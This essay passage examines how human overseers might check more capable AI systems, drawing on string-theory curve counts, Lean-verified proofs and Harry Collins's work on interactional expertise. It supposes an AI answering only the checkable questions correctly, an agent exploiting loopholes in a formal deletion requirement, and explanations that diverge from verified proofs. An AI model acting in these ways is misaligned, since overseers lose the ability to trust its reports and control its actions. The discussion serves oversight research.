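This defence is less help to an overseer, because it rests on how well people can work together in a language, and she has to apply a stricter test. Galison mentions that military censors declassified nearly all the electronic instruments from the war because they were confident that an instrument on its own would not reveal what it did in a radar set or a nuclear weapon. An overseer would have learned little from the instruments for the same reason.

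## Checking an answer without sharing the method: curve counts and computer-checked proofs

The physicists and engineers who built radar shared a building and an aim, and they had years to work out common terms. In Galison's account, a group of string theorists and a group of geometers started around 1990 with only one number in common, and they disagreed about its value.

### Two counts of the same curves

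The number came from the geometry of a quintic threefold, the set of solutions to one equation of degree five in a space of four complex dimensions. Geometers wanted to know how many rational curves of each degree lie on a typical quintic threefold. A rational curve is one that polynomials in a single parameter can trace. Straight lines have degree one, and conics have degree two. A rational curve of degree $d$ in the surrounding space has $5d+1$ adjustable parameters, and lying on the threefold imposes the same number of conditions, so there should be only finitely many of each degree. Counting them becomes much harder as the degree rises.

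Geometers already knew there were 2,875 lines. Galison credits the count of 609,250 conics to Joe Harris of Harvard in 1986, though other histories credit Sheldon Katz. Two Norwegian mathematicians then wrote a computer program to count the curves of degree three, and by 1990 it had produced a count of 2,682,549,425.

String theorists came to the same object from physics. Their theory needs six small extra dimensions, and a quintic threefold is one possible shape for them. The strength of certain interactions depends on how strings can wrap around curves in this shape, so a formula for that strength contains all the curve counts at once. The physicists worked out the same strength on a different "mirror" space, where the calculation was far easier, and set the two results equal:

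$$5 + \sum_{d \ge 1} n_d\, d^3 \frac{q^d}{1-q^d} = 5 + 2875\,q + 4876875\,q^2 + 8564575000\,q^3 + \dots$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of curves of degree $d$, and the powers of $q$ keep track of the degree. The numbers on the right come from the mirror space. On the left, the coefficient of $q^3$ is $27n_3 + n_1$, because a string can also wrap three times around a line. Therefore

$$n_3 = \frac{8564575000 - 2875}{27} = 317{,}206{,}375$$

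The coefficient of $q^2$ gives 609,250 conics in the same way. When the mathematicians tried to dismiss the physicists, the physicists offered counts up to degree ten within hours.

According to Galison, each group understood almost nothing of the other's approach. The geometers had no proof that two different spaces should give the same answer, and the physicists were thinking about colliding strings rather than families of curves. But the two values for degree three could not both be right. Soon afterwards the Norwegians found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave the physicists' number.

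Each side now had a reason to learn the other's work. The geometers had struggled for decades towards results that the physicists obtained easily, and the physicists wanted to understand the strange spaces their theory had led them to. The two groups began to write joint papers and hold conferences, and they developed a small shared vocabulary and set of procedures. Within a few years they were debating whether to train students who could work in both fields.

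The match was strong evidence because the two sides had used unrelated methods, which are very unlikely to agree on nine digits by chance. It also gave the geometers some reason to believe the counts for higher degrees, which they could not yet check. An overseer might treat an AI system in the same way, checking the answers she can and trusting the rest. But the physicists' formula produced all the counts together, so nobody could have tuned it to be right about degree three and wrong about degree four. An AI system that can tell which answers she will check could get those right and others wrong. She might also remember that it was the geometers who had made the mistake, although they had the stricter standards of proof.

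### What Lean checks

Two groups can use a shared number to test whether they agree, but the number doesn't show the reasoning behind it. A formal proof includes all of that reasoning, in a form that a computer can check without anyone having to follow it.

Lean is a widely used language for writing such proofs. It treats a mathematical statement as a type, much as programming languages treat "whole number" as a type, and it treats a proof as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the object has that type. If a step doesn't follow, the check fails. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, illustrates this in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) with an unfinished proof that no fraction squared equals 2, in which Lean has underlined one step in red.

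Lean checks a proof the same way whether it came from a student or from a model whose reasoning nobody understands. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, because Lean cannot check whether they express what people meant. A person also has to look at the axioms, which are statements the proof assumes without proving. A false axiom can be used to prove anything, and Lean's manual warns that the program cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent.

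The manual also distinguishes Lean proofs written in good faith, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead. To guard against attempts to mislead, it recommends a tool called Comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted environment, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where malicious code can do no damage. Outside the sandbox, it rechecks the proof with the kernel, a separate checker or both, and confirms that the proof establishes the person's statement. The Lean developers list "unaligned AI" among the few situations risky enough to need these precautions. They add that the check is useful only if the person wrote the right statement.

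These precautions became pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains how to read them. A sign error, the kind of mistake a formal check catches, has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code. But Lean's kernel recently had a soundness bug, which could let a false proof through, and this is one reason to use a separate checker as well.

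### When the statement isn't the one people meant

The Goldbach conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a deliberately misleading version of it. Instead of requiring two primes $p$ and $q$ to add up to an even number $n$, the formal statement in effect requires that

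$$p + q - n = 0$$

In school arithmetic, a sum minus $n$ is zero only when the sum equals $n$. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, and $6 - 20 = 0$. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for $n = 20$ and for every larger even number. Of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 was the right answer only for 6. Karazoupis reports that the proof passed six kernel checks.

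The kernels made no mistake, because the statement they checked is true. But all six received the same statement, so their agreement was no better evidence of what it meant than a single check. The two groups counting curves were better protected against a misstated problem, because each had set it up in its own terms.

Karazoupis made that mismatch on purpose, but OpenAI's release contains others that seem unintentional. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, quotes Xena's finding that for around 38 of 290 results, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Xena's impression is that it published before some of the formal versions were finished. A reader who saw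 only that the paper came with Lean code would have thought the check covered more than it did.

Sometimes a formal proof establishes the intended theorem, but the written explanation describes a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can blow up. They say the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in the English text. This does not cast doubt on the theorem Lean checked, but someone who reads the English to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no computer verified. Likewise, an AI system could give a sound proof with a plain-language account of its reasons that doesn't match the proof.

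Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve even the halting problem, so no program can guarantee to catch every mistranslation. Their result is about all possible texts and doesn't mean that any particular translation will go wrong.

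### From a checked proof to an understood one

Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Checking every step yourself doesn't necessarily bring understanding either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on an early manuscript as a graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked it all. When his supervisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none.

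The Jacobian conjecture shows how far apart checking and understanding can be. It concerns maps that turn $n$ complex numbers into $n$ others using polynomials. If one can undo such a map in a small region around every point, the conjecture held, one can undo it everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. It sends $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ to

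$$(1+z_1z_2)^3z_3 + z_2^2(1+z_1z_2)(4+3z_1z_2)$$
$$z_2 + 3z_1(1+z_1z_2)^2z_3 + 3z_1z_2^2(4+3z_1z_2)$$
$$2z_1 - 3z_1^2z_2 - z_1^3z_3$$

A reader can check by substitution that this map sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so it has no global inverse. A short calculation shows that its Jacobian determinant is always $-2$, so it has an inverse near every point. Within a day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had confirmed the example in Isabelle, a different proof assistant from Lean.

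None of this explains why such a map exists, a question the mathematician Terence Tao took up in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must all vanish, which looks like an extraordinary coincidence. Tao's explanation, which builds on other people's geometric accounts, starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Most cubics have three different roots, and any of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different inputs give the same output and one can't undo the multiplication everywhere.

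But if we already know roughly what the two factors were, and they have no root in common, we can tell which root of the cubic belongs to the linear factor. We can then recover both factors once we fix their scale, so the multiplication can be undone locally. The problem must still be cut down to three dimensions. For one choice of slice, the allowed pairs of polynomials need exactly three free coordinates, and the result is essentially Alpöge's map. Tao's digestion explains most of the miracle, but he says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for this last step, which he can verify by calculation.

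Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) reworked a model's proof more heavily in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and researchers had built much of a theory on the assumption that no method could lower the exponent. Claude lowered it to 1.9992. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it produced the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input.

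Claude's algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but works out only selected entries of the result. Fast multiplication methods split the job into a branching tree of smaller multiplications, and the algorithm skips any branch that doesn't contribute to a selected entry. Skipping branches wouldn't help much with most known methods, but the algorithm uses one in which many of the selected entries share branches.

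Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept the core of the algorithm and rewrote it without the specialist language of tensors so that outsiders could follow it. They replaced the model's route from the multiplication problem to 3SUM with published ones and derived a version that answers queries one at a time. They also told readers that they had left out some slightly faster but much more complicated algorithms. Anthropic then certified the main running times in Lean, though the list of certified theorems does not include the query version. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

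The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions about a random string of bits. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer them with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the mathematics with a small example:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Each $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in $f$ when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Bit 4 has influence 0.25, and no other bit has more than 0.02. The conjecture is that any such polynomial whose value stays between 0 and 1, and varies enough, has at least one bit whose influence is above a threshold that depends on the polynomial's degree but not on the number of bits. The probability that a quantum computer outputs yes is a polynomial of this kind, so if the conjecture is true, an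 ordinary computer can estimate that probability by reading the most influential bit, then the next, until little uncertainty remains.

A system at the startup PSI, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August then read the proof and wrote an exposition. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admits to not yet understanding the proof and writes, "*I'm* no longer an expert on my own conjecture!" Aaronson believes it because Lean certified it and those four experts have understood it. The two checks complement each other, since Lean is less likely to miss a bad step and experts are more likely to notice if Lean checked the wrong theorem.

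Even then, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos misstated the result to a large online following, saying that it killed "the dream of quantum supremacy". As Aaronson points out, the result rules out one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. It does not affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers. Formally checking a proof does not prevent people from misunderstanding what the theorem implies.

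These cases are encouraging about how much people can learn from a more capable system, but in each one most of the necessary vocabulary already existed, which an overseer can't count on. Tao needed roots and factors, which students learn about at school. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods, without success. The experts who read the Aaronson-Ambainis proof said that it draws on and extends several existing lines of work. These cases don't show how people would fare with a proof built around a concept they had never encountered.

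People also need time to understand a proof, and they have little of it when a model can produce a paper in three hours. Two researchers posted simpler proofs soon after OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Few of the 722 papers are likely to get that much attention. The preprint site Hexagon now labels papers by how far people understand them. It labels Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate disproof of the same hypothesis, "some parts".

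### Could a safety requirement be a theorem?

A formal language can carry certainty across a very large capability gap, provided that someone can state the question in it. Some questions about safety do have a formal statement. Suppose an AI agent writes a program to tidy up a company's files, and an overseer wants it to delete nothing outside a scratch folder $S$. She can write

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ and every file } f:\quad \text{Deletes}(x, f) \Rightarrow f \in S$$

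and ask the agent for a proof along with the program. She doesn't have to understand the code or the proof, and she gets an assurance about every input, where testing would cover only a sample. A smooth explanation can't win her over either, because she never has to read one. If the agent can't produce a proof, she refuses the program. This is an attractive arrangement for anyone worried about widening gaps. A more capable agent would be able to prove more, while her own task of reading the requirement would stay about the same size. Some AI safety researchers hope to extend the idea from programs to an AI system's actions in the world.

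The requirement above still has a gap. A program could overwrite every file in the company with zeros and satisfy it, because overwriting isn't deleting. If she adds a clause about overwriting, the program might still email the files to a stranger. Each gap is easy to fix once somebody has thought of it, but the proof won't reveal it. If the agent is looking for the program that meets the requirement with the least effort, it may well find the gaps before she does.

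Mathematicians have an advantage here because the Jacobian conjecture and 3SUM had been around for decades, and many people had worked with the statements and knew what they meant before any model proved anything. A safety requirement may be new when somebody proves that a program meets it. Researchers could narrow this gap by reusing requirements across many systems and paying people to find flaws in them, much as long use has tested the definitions in a mathematical library.

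Guarantees about the world outside the computer also need assumptions about hardware, networks and people. These assumptions serve as axioms, and Lean can't check whether they are true. For instance, a proof that a robot arm will never strike anyone might assume that its sensors always detect a person in time. If a dirty sensor misses someone, the arm could strike them even though the proof is valid.

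A more basic objection is that "harmless" has no agreed formal definition. The same chemistry lesson can help a student and a poisoner. To prove that a model is harmless, someone would have to specify which effects on people count as harm, over what period, and how much blame the model bears when a person misuses its answer. People already disagree about all of these in ordinary language. Anyone writing a formal definition would have to take a side, and a proof that a model met it could make that choice look like a mathematical result.

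A defender of formal guarantees can reply that keeping an agent away from the payroll or the weapons laboratory's network doesn't require a definition of harm. That seems right, and such narrow guarantees seem well worth having, but they work best for dangers the overseer can already name. In the earlier invented example, the reviewer was worried about a pattern she had no word for. The agent could define that pattern exactly in Lean, as a formula over the model's internal activity, and prove that its proposed change had some precise effect on it. The reviewer could be certain of the theorem and still not know whether the effect was a reason to approve the change or to stop it.

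## A sociologist among physicists: speaking a specialism without practising it

The reviewer in the earlier invented example could have had a perfect proof and still not known how to interpret it. She might do better if she could talk with specialists in their own terms, but she has no time to become one. Harry Collins, a British sociologist, has argued for decades that people can learn to speak the language of a specialism well enough to make sound technical judgements in it without learning to do the work.

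Collins is his own best-known example. In 1972 he began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists, who try to detect faint ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years attending nearly all their conferences and talking physics with them over coffee and meals. He couldn't do their calculations, help build their apparatus or contribute to their papers, but he could hold his own in a technical conversation, as he recalls in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017).

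### Fluency without practice

Collins distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a specialism's work and add to it, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the specialism's language without that ability. Galison regards interactional expertise as out-talk that an outsider has learned. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that interactional expertise is common. A gravitational-wave physicist practises only one or two of the field's many crafts and has to coordinate with everyone else by talking. Managers choose between technologies they have never built, and peer reviewers judge methods they have never used. Committees make technical decisions by talking about experimental results.

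Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people pick it up from each other without anyone spelling it out. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes an early gas laser with a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Scientists working from the circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept one lead short, which was essential, but the explanation only became widely known later.

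In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of the exchange. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already brought noise down to the level the big detectors needed, and that the longer arms would provide the rest of the required sensitivity, which seemed to rule out unpleasant surprises. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a configuration the big detectors would need to get enough light. It hadn't. He then asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration. Barish replied, "Of course," but considered such noise a matter of hard work rather than a fundamental obstacle.

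The invented reviewer never managed to ask a question like that. But Collins had help. He was relaying the doubts of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, and he knew that a former director had complained of new noise whenever the configuration changed. His fluency let him follow and use a disagreement among insiders. An overseer who talks to a single AI system may have nobody like Spero to learn from.

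Collins did not think his question gave him a say in building the detectors. Barish had to take responsibility for the judgement, whereas Collins wrote of himself that "nothing turns on what I think". Unlike Collins, an overseer makes the decision, even though the system knows more than she does.

### The talking lion

Wittgenstein said that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins thinks this is true because lions live with other lions. Their knees don't bend as ours do, so the language of a society of talking lions would not include chairs in the way ours does. But Collins thinks that a lion cub capable of conversation, if brought up among people, would learn to talk about chairs and recognise them, even though its knees don't bend like ours.

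He concludes that bodies and practices matter differently for groups and for individuals. A group can't develop a language of tennis unless some of its members play. Once the language exists, though, a person who has never held a racket can learn it from the players and come to understand the game. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle, because it separates what people can learn by talking from what they can learn only by doing, such as how to play.

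The strong interactional hypothesis holds that in any test involving language alone, nobody could tell a person with the fullest possible interactional expertise from a practitioner. Collins and Evans call it a bold conjecture, and say they began testing it on blind people without really believing it, to find where it failed.

If the hypothesis is true, an overseer could not tell from conversation alone whether an AI system can do what it talks about. She would have to watch it work, which is an awkward consequence for oversight that they do not discuss.

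### The imitation games

Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on a parlour game in which a man and a woman, both hidden, answer a judge's questions while one of them pretends to be the other sex. Collins and his colleagues went back to using people in every role. In their version, a judge who belongs to some group questions two hidden people, one who also belongs to it and one who is pretending to.

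Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, tested this with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. They expected success to depend on who had spent time listening to whom. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, but few people with ordinary vision hear much about being colour-blind. The experiments supported their expectation. Judges couldn't distinguish people who were well immersed in a group's language from its real members, but they could pick out those who weren't. The researchers say in a first-person account, quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), that judges couldn't pick out the colour-blind people who pretended to have ordinary vision. Collins leaves readers to work out which side did better in the perfect pitch experiment, but on his theory it should be the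 people with perfect pitch, because they live among people without it.

The games with blind people produced a larger contrast. Blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, and sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time.

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, ran a separate test with a different design. They asked blind and sighted people to describe their thoughts while crossing a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Other participants judged the transcripts one at a time. The results also suggested that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge by spending time among its members. Arsal and colleagues point out that some judges in the original games probably asked harder questions than others. Some participants also played several roles, but the analysis treated every result as independent. These flaws make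 the 86% and 13% less precise than they look, though they are unlikely to explain such a large gap on their own.

Collins himself played the pretender in 2005, before the games with blind people. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine more physicists from the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

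The rules helped the sociologist by banning mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate. The answers were also edited to remove obvious signs of style. In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and Evans, the reviewer objects that mathematics is central to the work, and reports that an experimental physicist in the field confirmed this. The reviewer would also rather have a paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a fluent sociologist.

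### The test of 2015

By 2015 Collins had spent several years going to only about one meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much he had forgotten. The Cardiff physicist Sathyaprakash set eight new questions. One was about which telescopes astronomers should point at an event a day after it happened, and another was about how a tenfold increase in laser power would affect a detector's sensitivity. This time astronomers and social scientists answered as well. Markers read the answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so totals could range from 8 to 32.

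| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists familiar with his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

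The specialists rated Collins close to the physicists and well ahead of everyone else. The astronomers worked in the same department as some of the specialists, and one had sat on committees that reviewed such research, yet they did little better than the social scientists. This is some evidence against the Physics World reviewer's preference for a physicist from another field, but referees may need to check the mathematics, which a test like this leaves out.

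Markers who knew little about the subject could not rank the experts. The ordinary social scientists gave every group between 17 and 20, with Collins at the top and the physicists level with the social scientists. Two physicists from outside the field who also marked the answers gave the specialists 22 and everyone else 18 on average. One marked almost at random. The other gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19, separating them more clearly than the specialists themselves had. Collins finds this puzzling and thinks his style may explain it.

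An overseer who asks several AI systems the same question and picks the most expert-sounding answer would be in the position of the ordinary social scientists. The other pair of social scientists gives some reason for hope, because they ranked the groups in roughly the same order as the specialists did. Perhaps knowing a little about a field helps people judge answers before they can give good ones themselves, though with only two markers this is no more than a suggestion.

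### How fluency fades

Collins gave himself 28 and the physicists 23. People tend to agree with their own answers, so he checked where he had marked the physicists down. The most revealing case was a question about why the designers of the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector, wanted to put it underground. Collins thought the main reason was wind, because moving air changes in density, which slightly changes its gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors. The physicists gave a different answer, and Collins marked it wrong.

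Collins had been right a decade earlier. Since then, physicists had found that the effect of the air was small and that tiny seismic ripples mattered more. Collins learned this only after many inquiries. "I thought the physicists were all wrong and I was right," he writes. Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise always decays in this way because practitioners keep changing a specialism's language, so an outsider has to keep listening to them.

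Collins still felt fluent, and the specialists still gave him 25. An overseer whose knowledge was slightly out of date might likewise reject a correct report from an AI system and feel confident in doing so. In a field that moves faster than gravitational-wave physics, her knowledge could become that outdated in much less than ten years.

### Knowing whom to believe

Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the search for gravitational waves, published a paper in 1996 that linked signals from his early detectors to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider, the paper looks as if it could win a Nobel Prize. Collins asked around the field and found that nobody else had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that physicists treated the paper as if it didn't exist. In 2015 Collins and his colleagues ran it through the automatic screening at arXiv, the site where physicists post papers, and it passed easily.

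Collins calls the missing skill domain-specific discrimination, the ability of specialists to judge one another. It depends on knowing people's records, biases and reputations, and he found that he was losing it faster than his physics. After LIGO's first detection in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from two days of discussion. They came from 45 people. He knew only about 20 of them, and thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He once told a physicist that an argument in the discussion seemed very weird, and the physicist replied that it was less weird considering who had made it. Collins couldn't have judged that himself because he didn't know the person. Getting to know a community takes years, whereas he could fill gaps in his physics with a few emails.

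An overseer would need to know something similar about an AI system, such as which subjects it tends to be overconfident about. She may not have years to learn this before a new model replaces the old one. If she consults many copies of the same model, they may share the same biases, so she might not be able to use one to check another as physicists do with their colleagues.

### The critics

Much of the philosophical dispute concerns Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently, and Collins takes her as evidence that people can learn about the world through conversation. The philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and could extrapolate from that. Collins answers that if so little bodily experience is enough, conversation must have given Madeleine most of her understanding.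 His answer seems fair, but it doesn't show that conversation alone would be enough. Collins and Evans now think the strong hypothesis needs changing for some people with conditions from birth, because missing early experience can affect how the brain develops.

Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins, and Francisco Lima raised a more practical objection. They distinguished learning by talk alone, learning by talk while close enough to see the work, and learning by doing the work, and argued that each leads to a different level of understanding. They said there was "not a single example" of interactional expertise gained by talk alone; even Collins had visited the detectors.

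Replying in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) agree that seeing the work helps but deny that it is necessary. Collins says he learned little from the sites, where a visitor mostly sees concrete covers and steel tubes. At a smaller detector in Tokyo, his host explained that stray light from the walls of the beam tube could not be causing the detector's noise, because knocking the tube made no difference to the output. Collins later passed this on to LIGO's project manager, who had believed the opposite and changed his mind. Collins can't remember whether he knocked on the tube himself, and he thinks it doesn't matter.

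The blind participants come closest to the missing example. A sighted judge asked one of them how accurately a person can judge whether a tennis ball has landed on the line. The participant answered that players are rarely in a position to see along the line, and that even a line judge would probably miss a gap of one millimetre. It's a good answer, but anyone who knows how small a millimetre is could have worked out much of it. The participants had also lost their sight in early childhood rather than at birth. The hypothesis is hard to test because someone who fails may not have had enough conversation, and someone who passes may have learned from more than conversation.

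Ribeiro and Lima also argued that the games partly measure the judges. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly think colour-blind people read traffic lights by the position of the lamp, so they can catch a pretender by asking about them. Judges with ordinary vision struggle to think of an equally good question. Collins and Evans accept that judges affect the result, but point out that a pretender still has to give plausible answers. Someone designing a test of an AI system would get her best questions from knowing what an impostor is likely to get wrong.

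Even if Collins and Evans are right that practice isn't necessary in principle, Ribeiro and Lima may be right about how to train overseers. An overseer with a few months to learn has good reason to try some of the work.

Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy proposed a looser definition that would count anyone who could interact "interestingly and productively" with practitioners, so that more members of the public could contribute to science. Collins and Evans, who had used similar words themselves in 2002, now reply that such a definition would let in people who only believe they understand. They give the example of parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for their children's autism. These parents had a strong interest in the question, but they couldn't tell a credible paper from a cranky one because they hadn't spent time among the specialists.

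Collins and Evans want the public to have a say in political decisions about technology. They disagree with Plaisance and Kennedy about who can settle technical questions, and there the stricter standard seems right for overseers too. They say that a clear explanation of science can make readers feel they understand it when they don't. AI systems are very good at clear explanations, so an overseer should not take her sense of understanding as proof that she is fluent. Collins and Evans suggest that people who claim fluency ask themselves which questions they would fail in an imitation game, and whether those failures would undermine the judgements they want to make.

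### Are language models fluent outsiders?

If people can learn a practice from its language, a language model, which has read a great deal about tennis and never played, might seem to be a perfect case of interactional expertise. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) admits that his theory is in one way favourable to recent AI, because he never agreed with philosophers who said that a computer needs a body to be intelligent. He objects that models learn from the internet and have not grown up in a society, as the lion cub would have.

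Collins and Thorne make a more specific objection, that models learn mainly from writing and so miss the stage at which specialists decide what to take seriously. New scientific ideas begin in conversation within small, closed groups, and most never get any further. Collins once asked gravitational-wave physicists why they would ignore a professional-looking paper from the fringe of their field. Their reasons included that they had never heard of the author or the journal and that the paper's attack on relativity was out of date. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might learn some of these judgements from patterns in published work, but they think a rule based on such patterns would also reject every radical new idea.

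Collins and Thorne altered the Monty Hall problem to show how models cope with something new. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant has a better chance of winning the car after switching to the remaining box. Their version takes place after an apocalypse. In April 2025 they gave it to 20 models and model settings, including ChatGPT o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. All 20 advised switching. All ten people who answered considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk, to a car with no petrol.

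The comparison is weaker than it looks. Collins and Thorne excluded four of the fourteen people who replied, including two who answered only "yes" or "no" without mentioning goats. They also explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people first, which may have prompted them to look for a twist. Still, it is striking that models of that date failed 20 times out of 20.

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the puzzle within a year or two, because people would write about it. They explain earlier improvements similarly, saying that models absorb changes in human discussion. This makes their theory hard to refute with puzzles, since they can attribute any later success to something a model has read. A better test is a problem whose answer nobody had written down. Claude's 3SUM algorithm and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, both from 2026, are such answers,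 and they contradict the claim that models fail once a question goes beyond the written record.

Collins and Thorne do allow that computers could contribute to what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on procedure that only set puzzles remain. Mathematical proof could fall into this category, but Claude's algorithm overturned a standard assumption, and nobody had set Claude that puzzle. If hypernormal science includes work like that, their exception covers a lot of what people mean by research.

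Their point about conversation is better supported. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked a panel of models to write up a discovery by LIGO of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses circling a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two pointed out that a neutron star can't be much heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO could not have detected the pair, because the signal's frequency would be too low. However, the prompt stated the discovery as a fact and asked for a paper, so a model may have known the claim was wrong and followed instructions anyway. Collins and colleagues don't test this. An overseer would want to know which happened, because a system that lacks the knowledge needs different treatment from one that has it and doesn't volunteer it.

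The same study configured a version of GPT-5.1 to treat ten fringe papers on gravitational waves as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Two physicists marked its answers to six basic questions between 0 and 2 out of 10, and those of the ordinary GPT-5.1 between 6 and 10. The fringe version was just as fluent, and the non-physicists on the team say they could not have detected the difference without the physicists' help. They included Collins, who has passed imitation games in gravitational-wave physics. The result is evidence about how well listeners can judge such answers, but it shows little about what GPT-5.1 understands, because a person could follow the same instructions.

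Models can also learn from conversation when they have access to it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models extracted tacit knowledge from experts' conversations, and that novices learned more from what the models extracted than from the experts' own statements of what they knew. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model in a community of physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did. They say it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins scored 25 without one.

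Current models therefore probably have a good deal of interactional expertise in practices that people have written about at length. It is less clear how they would do in practices where the important knowledge is still mostly spoken. Repeating the 2015 test with a current model among those answering could show this. The test would need new questions, since the old ones are now in print.

### A specialism with no human practitioners

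Collins learned from people who did the work, but no person practises the specialism of the agent in the invented example. He doesn't discuss whether anyone could become fluent in such a specialism, though his account of the lion suggests an answer. A model trained on human writing resembles the cub brought up among people, so we should expect to understand much of what it says. We should expect to understand less from an agent that has learned from thousands of its own experiments and exchanges results mainly with other agents, because it has begun to resemble a lion living among lions.

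If those agents develop a language for talking about their work, a person might learn it by joining in. The separation principle gives some reason for optimism, because she would not need to be able to do the work herself. But the agents would have to answer her questions and correct her mistakes for as long as it took, and their language would have to change slowly enough for her to keep up. If a single agent has found the pattern and never needed to describe it to anyone, there may be no language for her to learn. Collins holds that people who can do the work of a specialism have also learned to talk about it, because they need the language to learn the work, but this need not be true of a machine.

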